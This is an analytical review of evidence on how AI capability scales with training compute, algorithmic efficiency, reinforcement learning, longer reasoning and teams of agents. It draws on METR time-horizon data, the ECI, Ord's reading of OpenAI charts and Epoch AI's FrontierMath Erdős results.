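If a method's gain grows with the size of the training run, measured efficiency can rise for years without any new discovery. The first version of Gundlach's paper illustrates this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs of equal performance grows by about 63 per cent a year, only because the runs get larger, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of 2. A forecast that extends the LSTM trend would predict rapid progress in methods even if researchers had stopped finding new ones.

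Part of the past growth in efficiency therefore depended on larger training runs. Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 3.5-fold a year, as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The paper itself mentions a gain of only about 20-fold at that size, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap between LSTMs and transformers that it reports for smaller runs.

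The 155-fold figure does not apply directly to AI systems doing research on today's chips, because those chips allow training runs far larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP. By the same extrapolation, a developer that could already train with 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017 would have gained the full 21,400-fold efficiency improvement from adopting the same methods, without more compute. If compute stays fixed, the gains from known methods stop growing, but a new method still gives its full benefit at the scale developers have already reached.

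With fixed compute, the rate of efficiency growth therefore depends heavily on how often researchers find something comparable to the transformer. Excluding the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the revised figures imply that a developer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP throughout would have gained about tenfold in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. Adding a fivefold gain from data and tokenisation raises this to 1.9-fold a year. More than half of the tenfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from correcting a mistake about model size and data. Developers cannot correct that mistake again, so this part of the gain is an even weaker guide to future progress. These rates also reflect the work of human researchers, and automated ones might find improvements faster.

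Forethought argues that scale-dependence could make rapid progress with fixed compute either less or more likely. Scale-dependence lowers the estimate of how fast efficiency would have grown in the past without larger runs. But it also makes the past a less reliable guide, because different methods may become worthwhile at each level of compute. If automated research began when developers could train with 10³² FLOP, it might find many methods that would have been useless at 10²⁷. There is little direct evidence for this, since the transformer is the only change of slope that these experiments measured.

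Fixed compute may also make such methods harder to discover. Forethought notes that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, because its advantage might still be 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The first version's measurements show only about a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a similar mistake could hide much of it. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between many small experiments and a few large ones. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be especially good at finding methods that help at every size, because these can be found in small experiments. The same search could miss methods that need scale. In the 50-million-parameter nanoGPT model, sparse attention roughly doubled the compute required, so a system that screened ideas only at that size would have rejected it.

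## Benchmark scores and time horizons set against compute

Ablation experiments measure loss in small models, which reveals little about how useful large models become. To study usefulness, researchers compare the growth of effective compute with the growth of measured capability among the leading models. The ECI and the 50 per cent time horizon both cover enough years for this comparison.

### What a tenfold increase has bought

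The calculation needs four growth rates:

- Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.
- Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year as measured by loss, or about tenfold by Anson Ho's personal best guess for all of training.
- The ECI of the best models has risen by about 15 points a year. On the index's original scale they gained 0.55 a year, which converts to 13 or 16 points depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as 130.
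- The time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days if one counts only from 2023. These are METR's figures from January 2026, as cited by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The 95 per cent interval for the faster rate is 107 to 161 days.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is 1.18 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 15 = 1.18). A gain of 15 ECI points a year is then about 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold a year. Its elasticity with respect to effective compute is ln 6.9 / ln 15, or 0.71, so a 1 per cent increase in effective compute goes with a time horizon about 0.7 per cent longer.

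| | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 15 times | 50 times |
| ECI points per tenfold effective compute | 13 | 9 |
| Horizon elasticity, trend since 2023 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Horizon elasticity, trend since 2019 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Horizon growth per tenfold, trend since 2023 | 5.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Horizon growth per tenfold, trend since 2019 | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
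| ECI points a year from efficiency alone | 6 | 9 |

The higher the estimate of efficiency growth, the less capability each efficiency gain adds, because the same rise in capability is spread over more effective compute. Raising the estimate from threefold to tenfold growth therefore adds less than 3 points to efficiency's yearly contribution. Combining a high estimate with the first column's 13 points per tenfold increase counts some of the progress twice.

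The two measures agree fairly well over the recent period. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every 122 days, close to METR's 131. For the slower trend since 2019, one doubling would correspond to about 8 points.

### How firm the trends are

The compute figures have become less reliable since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the training compute of newer models are scarce, and Ho wrote in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If training compute had stayed constant for a year while the ECI rose by 15 points, and a tenfold increase in compute added 13 points, efficiency would have had to grow 15-fold that year.

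METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. This makes the conversion between compute and benchmark points look even stranger. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the new one would be 28.5. If compute grows fivefold a year and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 13 points, efficiency would have to grow roughly 30-fold a year instead of threefold. At 9 points per tenfold increase, it would have to grow roughly 300-fold instead of tenfold.

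Part of the acceleration may come from the measurement. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate.

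The time horizon has its own problems at the upper end. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks in METR's January suite that should take a person eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so METR relies on estimates of how long the rest take. METR also scores its tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as unclear goals, and no task has more than eight.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly increased with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relation was close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,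 although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured while time horizons are rising through the 2-to-30-minute range overstates how much the same increase in compute will lengthen them later.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with a new suite that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A single rate of conversion from compute to capability is unlikely to hold for both verifiable tasks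 and tasks that require judgment.

### Models that share a method

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family avoids having to guess how fast methods improved. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

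Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same body of text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann's equation to calculate each model's loss, and then the least compute that could have reached it. After this adjustment, a single slope of 0.454 explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute thus multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

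For the ECI, Tadepalli notes that Ho, Denain and colleagues attributed a yearly gain of 0.27 on their original scale to compute and 0.30 to better methods, using Meta's Llama models to help separate the two. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the gain from compute comes to 10 or 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The estimate of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use for the exponential of the ECI equals 15 points per tenfold increase. However, that estimate comes from a regression across many developers' models, so it may include some of the effect of better methods.

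These results suggest that a tenfold increase in compute with an unchanged method adds about 10 to 15 ECI points and slightly less than triples the time horizon. That fits the horizon trend since 2019 better than the faster trend since 2023. However, the estimate rests on only two model families, and neither includes a model with the long reasoning and post-training of current systems.

It is also unclear whether the returns are constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe the ECI as nearly linear in the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. But Whitfill and colleagues found signs of flattening in the largest models of their two families, and a curve that allowed for flattening fitted slightly better.

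### Efficiency as whatever is left over

Whitfill and colleagues used their slope to estimate how fast methods had improved. If the horizon depends only on effective compute, then

growth of efficiency = (growth of horizon / elasticity) − growth of training compute

where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the longer horizons. Whatever physical compute does not supply counts as efficiency. They obtained 1.27, or about 3.5-fold growth a year, with an interval from 2- to 37-fold.

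From this, Tadepalli calculates that software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 in natural logarithms, and efficiency grows by 1.27 on the same scale, so software's share is 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50). The interval for efficiency growth gives a range of 31 to 71 per cent. The share is 40 per cent using the slower efficiency growth that Ho and colleagues measured on loss, and 52 per cent using the split of the ECI.

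Efficiency's share of the progress also depends on the period. With the same slope and the same growth in compute, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days implies that efficiency grew 3.8-fold a year and accounted for 47 per cent of the progress. A doubling every 131 days implies 16-fold growth a year and a share of 65 per cent. Tadepalli nevertheless applies the 46 per cent figure to the faster trend since 2023 when calculating how quickly AI systems could take over research tasks. If the slope of 0.454 holds for recent models, this understates software's contribution.

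Cunningham and colleagues compare this kind of estimate with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. Using such an estimate can lead to circular reasoning. The estimate of 3.5-fold efficiency growth relies on the slope from the Llama and Qwen families, so it provides no new evidence for that slope. Multiplying it by fivefold compute growth and comparing the result with a doubling every 196 days would give an elasticity of 0.45, which agrees with the slope because the slope was used to make the estimate.

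Many benchmark-based estimates have this weakness, because they assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute and solve for the efficiency growth that fits. Anson Ho's tenfold guess draws partly on such estimates, so the earlier table's figure of 9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute is partly circular. The threefold figure is more independent because Ho and colleagues derived it from loss. They assumed a scaling law, but nothing about how loss relates to benchmark scores. Their figure covers only the initial training on text, though, so 13 points per tenfold increase is too high if post-training has added further efficiency.

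Methods that help large runs more than small ones can increase the share of capability growth that compute doesn't seem to explain, even without new discoveries. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. When good methods are plentiful, compute is smaller than efficiency, so capability equals compute squared, and ten times the compute brings a hundredfold gain. A researcher who expected only a tenfold gain would attribute the other factor of ten to methods, even though no new ones had been discovered.

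### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues went on to ask what would happen to time horizons if developers could no longer expand their compute at the past rate. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon grows as a power of effective compute, so its growth rate is a fixed multiple of the combined growth rates of training compute and efficiency.
2. Efficiency improves through experiments, and each further improvement takes more experimental compute. Over time, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.
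3. Training and experimental compute keep constant shares of the total, so both grow as fast as the total does.
4. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of total R&D compute. If one halves, so does the other.

The estimate of the ratio comes from OpenAI's history. From 2018 to 2025, its total R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so by this measure capability hardly lagged behind compute. The elasticity is higher than 0.454 because the additional compute was also used for experiments that improved the methods.

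Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. On this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth. If returns to compute also flatten, for which there is weak evidence, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven.

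The forecast starts from the older trend, in which horizons doubled about every seven months, so the dates would be earlier if the recent, faster pace continued. A more important limitation is that the second step assumes only experimental compute limits research, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving methods on a fixed stock of chips. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent, instead of 50.

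In this model, software accounts for 46 per cent of past progress, but software efficiency grew because experimental compute grew, and its growth would fade if compute stopped growing. Unless something else, such as AI labour, could replace the growing stock of chips, the 46 per cent share therefore can't be used to estimate how much progress would continue with fixed compute.

### Reliable steps and long tasks

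Time horizons can grow quickly while accuracy on short questions barely moves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. The longest task it can finish with probability s then has

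H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For even odds, s is 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress, especially if a model's economic value depends on the length of task it can complete.

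Near perfect accuracy, the horizon H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so making it ten times longer requires cutting the error rate to a tenth. That means going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, for example, which can take a great deal of compute. If errors per step fell only as fast as reducible loss does in the corrected Hoffmann equation, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon about 1.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues found that it lengthened 2.8-fold within model families. Either errors on these tasks fall faster than average loss, or larger models also get better at something the formula leaves out, such as recovering from mistakes.

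To test the idea, Sinha and colleagues removed the need for knowledge and planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

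All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn would produce that result. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although their first answers were hardly better, so a single-step test would have missed most of the benefit of size. With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law.

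The experiment also showed that accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that it stays constant. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. If accuracy is measured on the first few steps, the formula overestimates how well models that answer directly will do on long tasks. It may underestimate systems that can check and repair their work.

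### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The last column of the table bears on an older dispute about emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities appear this way, it may not be possible to predict them from a smooth trend in effective compute.

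Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. In the table, errors per step fall by the same factor from each row to the next, but the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from almost nothing to 37 per cent, then to 90 per cent, and then levels off. A metric that gave partial credit for each correct step would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that apparent jumps in arithmetic became gradual when they measured how far an answer was from the correct one.

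This explains many sudden rises in scores, but probably not every sudden change in a model. In the artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built, networks learned individual subtasks rather abruptly, although the average over hundreds of subtasks improved smoothly. An all-or-nothing score can still be the better guide to practical value, since a program with one wrong line may be as useless as a program with ten, even if partial credit is better for predicting the effect of more compute.

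The same gain in compute efficiency can therefore raise a benchmark score by very different amounts, depending on the model's starting error rate. If the model makes errors on 10 per cent of steps, a method that halves this rate raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 0.003 to only 0.6 per cent. If the error rate starts at 1 per cent, the same method raises the chance of success from 37 to 61 per cent, and if it starts at 0.1 per cent, by only 5 percentage points.

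### Where capability lags and where it keeps pace

The table below compares how a tenfold increase in effective compute affects different measures. For loss, it assumes that efficiency gains act exactly like additional compute.

| Yardstick | Effect of ten times the effective compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, at Chinchilla's scale | falls by less than 3% | 0.014 |
| Reducible loss, corrected Hoffmann equation | falls by 34% | 0.18 |
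| ECI | rises by 9 to 13 points | depends on the choice of zero |
| Time horizon, within two model families | grows 2.8-fold | 0.45 |
| Time horizon, trend of the best models | grows 2.1- to 5.2-fold | 0.33 to 0.71 |

The elasticities for loss measure how much it falls as compute grows. Capability grows far more slowly than compute when measured by total loss, and the gap is smaller but still clear when measured by reducible loss. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark must eventually grow more slowly too, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The ECI rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, but whether that counts as slow depends on how much capability a point represents. The time horizon grows only somewhat more slowly than effective compute. A threefold gain in efficiency lengthens it by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2.

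These time horizons come from tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, and horizons on everyday research work appear to be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with OpenAI's records of how often its models complete internal research tasks without human help. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and the July result was about the same as the average for the period. Naam would have expected about four hours based on the ECI of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He adds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

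By this measure, capability lags far behind compute. But the set of internal tasks isn't fixed. If researchers assign harder or vaguer work as models improve, the measured horizon can stay flat while the models get better. This weakens the flat trend as evidence that extra compute has stopped helping with real work. The 16-fold difference in level is stronger evidence for a separate claim, that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones.

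## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and parallel agents

The Llama and Qwen models used in the within-family estimates differ mainly in pre-training, the initial training on text. Since 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, developers have put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents. Most of the evidence on how this compute affects capability is based on the share of problems solved on a fixed test, a measure that is most informative in the middle of its range.

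### How the compute becomes a score

In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer to a problem that a program can check, such as a mathematics question. Training makes reasoning that ended in a correct answer more likely. The model learns very little per token from this. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the most a model can learn from predicting one token at 16 bits early in pre-training and a few bits later. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether its final answer was right, which is at most one bit. If the reasoning and answer total 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token.

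In longer reasoning, the model writes more tokens before it answers, so it can try several approaches and check its steps. Each token takes compute, but the model's parameters do not change.

With repeated sampling, the same model attempts a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. How this changes a test score depends on how difficult the problems are. Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which a model solves in one attempt out of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000:

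| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Starting from 10 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 25 percentage points to the score, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute. As with the skill-frequency theory, this pattern arises because the problems are spread evenly over levels of difficulty. If most problems were either easy or hopeless, extra attempts would add almost nothing.

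A small test of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, was closer to the second case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If all the problems had been equally difficult for it, it would have solved about 11 across the two runs.

Repeated sampling also needs a way to pick out the right answer. Unlike separate attempts, parallel agents can divide up a task and share what they find.

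### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for reasoning before an answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord could tell from their markings that each covers about a hundredfold range. A later chart, from the launch of o3, extends the data for reinforcement learning.

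| Compute that increased | Factor | Accuracy | Growth in the odds of a correct answer per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, o1 | 100 | about 20 to 80% | 4.0 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 | about 33 to 66% | 2.0 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 | about 26 to 88% | 2.1 times |

The last column converts Ord's readings into odds and shows how closely the two charts for reinforcement learning agree. On a logarithmic scale, the odds grow half as fast with reinforcement learning as with longer reasoning, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times the compute with reinforcement learning and 100 times with longer reasoning. In general, the factor for reinforcement learning is the square of the factor for longer reasoning, so ten times the reinforcement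 learning gives about the same improvement as √10, or roughly three, times as many reasoning tokens.

If an efficiency gain works like extra compute, its effect follows from the same slopes. Around the middle of the range, tripling the efficiency of reasoning adds about 14 percentage points on AIME, and tripling the efficiency of reinforcement learning adds about 7.

Ord checked the rule by comparing successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. The gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 was also about threefold on tests of software repair and science. The second comparison is weaker support because OpenAI has not published a figure confirming the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning that Ord would expect for GPT-5 from his rule.

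His comparison with pre-training is rougher still. He cites two estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth a thousandfold increase in inference. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, a similar step through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times the compute. An error in either ratio changes the result greatly. With 1.5 tenfold increases instead of two, the step would take about 30,000 times the compute.

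### Why it was cheap at first

Developers could still greatly increase the compute used for reinforcement learning because they started from almost none. Ord illustrates this with o1 and o3. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, or about 9 per cent. Once each uses 1 unit, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. By the rule above, each tenfold increase adds about 15 points on AIME.

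A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Ord thought other leading developers were not far behind. He estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

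### Longer answers and better answers

Reinforcement learning helps a model give better answers of the same length and make use of much longer reasoning. In Ord's example, moving from an ordinary model to a reasoning model brought a modest improvement at a fixed number of tokens and a much larger one from reasoning about 30 times as long.

This split matters mainly for costs, because a developer pays for reinforcement learning once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Early reasoning models cost perhaps 1 per cent more to train than the models they were built on, but reaching their headline scores took about 30 times as much inference compute.

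The split is less clear as an account of what caused the improvement. Ord himself says the model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively without reinforcement learning. The larger part of the gain therefore required both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and can't be attributed to either alone. Ord describes longer reasoning as giving the model more time to solve a problem, not more intelligence, but the two can't be told apart from a test score or a time horizon.

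### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

The o1 charts show two steady upward lines, which look encouraging. Ord has warned about this kind of chart in a separate essay, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises as showing that such charts "can be highly misleading". Suppose a model scores 20 per cent at a cost of $1 per problem, 50 per cent at $10 and 80 per cent at $100. These points lie on a straight line when cost is on a logarithmic axis, but going from 20 to 50 per cent costs an extra $9 per problem, while going from 50 to 80 per cent costs an extra $90. On a linear axis, the curve would rise steeply and then flatten sharply.

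Slopes are also easy to misread. On a logarithmic compute axis, halving the slope squares the factor by which compute has to grow for the same gain, rather than doubling it. When the axis has no numbers, as in OpenAI's charts, readers cannot tell how much compute any point represents.

A logarithmic axis is still a sensible choice when compute grows by a constant factor each year, because equal steps along the axis then take equal amounts of time. Efficiency gains have a similar effect to growth in compute. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the model in the example reaches 80 per cent for $10. In the same discussion, Ord objects more broadly that such steady progress depends on exponentially growing inputs, which cannot go on forever.

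### Ceilings, replies and newer models

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that reinforcement learning is much less efficient than pre-training and that its benefits carry over less well to other tasks. It explains that developers use it anyway because, after so much pre-training, reinforcement learning can improve a model further with little compute, even if it scales worse. That is a good reason to start using reinforcement learning, but it becomes weaker as reinforcement learning approaches half of the training budget.

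Scaling experiments suggest that the straight lines are parts of S-curves, as Ord also presumed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. An S-curve has a ceiling, so a better method can either bring the model to the same ceiling with less compute or raise the ceiling. For a developer already close to the ceiling, even a tenfold efficiency gain adds little to performance. A blog commentary of the same name (2025) considers the ability to predict the ceiling of a large run from small ones the paper's main contribution, more valuable than its training recipe.

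Ord's slopes therefore hold for one developer's methods over a limited range. He also made a broader forecast that compute would bring less progress after October 2025, and thought developers might have lost an effective way to turn more compute into more intelligence. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's benchmark index rose almost twice as fast from that month, and that faster growth in compute was not the reason. This is evidence against a general slowdown, but it doesn't test the slopes, because better methods could have raised the index even if reinforcement learning scales as badly as Ord estimated. In a later comment, Ord adds that reinforcement learning works for tasks with checkable results that developers care about, so benchmarks now represent other abilities less well than before.

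### Many agents at once

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of a million tokens. To reason for longer than that, a model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. Ord guesses that returns to longer reasoning fall somewhat beyond the window, which could make a group of agents a competitive way to use the compute. But ten agents that write 900,000 tokens each also have to rely on summaries, because none of them has room to read everything the others wrote.

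In the best-known case, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours (about 100 years of agent time), had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In an October 2026 essay, Naam objects that the number of agents measures only what OpenAI put in. Determining what the additional agents contributed would require knowing how far 1,000 or 100 agents would have got.

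His review of experiments with teams of agents separates speed from the ability to solve harder problems. More agents can work through many separate problems faster, in the best case in proportion to their number. On harder problems, he finds that the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He describes the clearest evidence from larger teams as logarithmic or weaker, and the gains at 100 agents as far below what growth models assume. In one such model, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour speeds up software improvement about 2.6-fold. The table extends these assumptions and some weaker ones, with the output of a single agent set at 1:

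| Assumed return to more agents | 100 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies output by 2.6 | about 570 | about 2.5 trillion |
| Output proportional to agents | 100 | 1 billion |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 10 | about 32,000 |
| Power law with exponent 0.2 | 2.5 | 63 |
| Each doubling adds 1 | 7.6 | 31 |

The choice of curve decides the outcome, as the large differences in the last column show. Naam extrapolates the experiments to a billion agents and finds them orders of magnitude below the growth models. Measurements at 100 agents support that comparison only weakly, because a billion is ten million times more. A power law with an exponent of 0.44 also gives 7.6 at 100 agents, the same as the last row, but about 9,100 at a billion. It would be hard to tell these two curves apart with noisy results from a few team sizes. Some flattening is also unavoidable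 where the results are scores on a fixed test. Naam calls the experiments imperfect, wishes there were more data and expects to revise his conclusion.

Other experience with large teams of agents is mixed. At Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, a team of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". An agent that could delegate work to other agents, among other tools, was no more accurate than a basic agent on a collection of open conjectures about number sequences.

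These results may soon be out of date, because many of these agents were not trained to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for exchanging messages, and rewards them for achieving shared objectives. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the writer had expected people to carefully design how agents are organised, but now thinks AI systems can learn to do this too. If so, the curve itself could rise from one generation of models to the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that a forecast needs to consider both how fast technology supplies research effort and how fast it improves people's ability to use more of that effort at once.

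How much Naam's finding limits automated AI research depends on the kind of research. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs, for which large teams look least useful. The ablation experiments give this some support, since two changes accounted for most of the measured growth in efficiency. But one of these was a better division of compute between model size and data, which DeepMind worked out by training over 400 models, and much of that work could run in parallel.

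### Sixty-eight open problems

A set of unsolved mathematics problems shows what happens when a developer or researcher keeps paying for inference. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems from the hundreds that the twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose ones he considered important and difficult. An AI model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with at most $300 of inference and 72 hours of working time.

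Four of the five models tested solved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000:

| | Problems solved | Compute | Compute per problem solved |
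|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | 2 | about $20,000 | $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | $44,000 |
| Difference | 3 | about $200,000 | $67,000 |

Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. This ratio is not a scaling law, because the number of attempts varied by problem and some of the money was spent solving the same problem again. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $5,000 in total, so about 98 per cent of the money was spent on failed attempts. The model solved the two problems from the benchmark run on every attempt, six for one and four for the other, while 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions. More attempts help most with problems that the model solves only some of the time, and only three problems were clearly of this kind.

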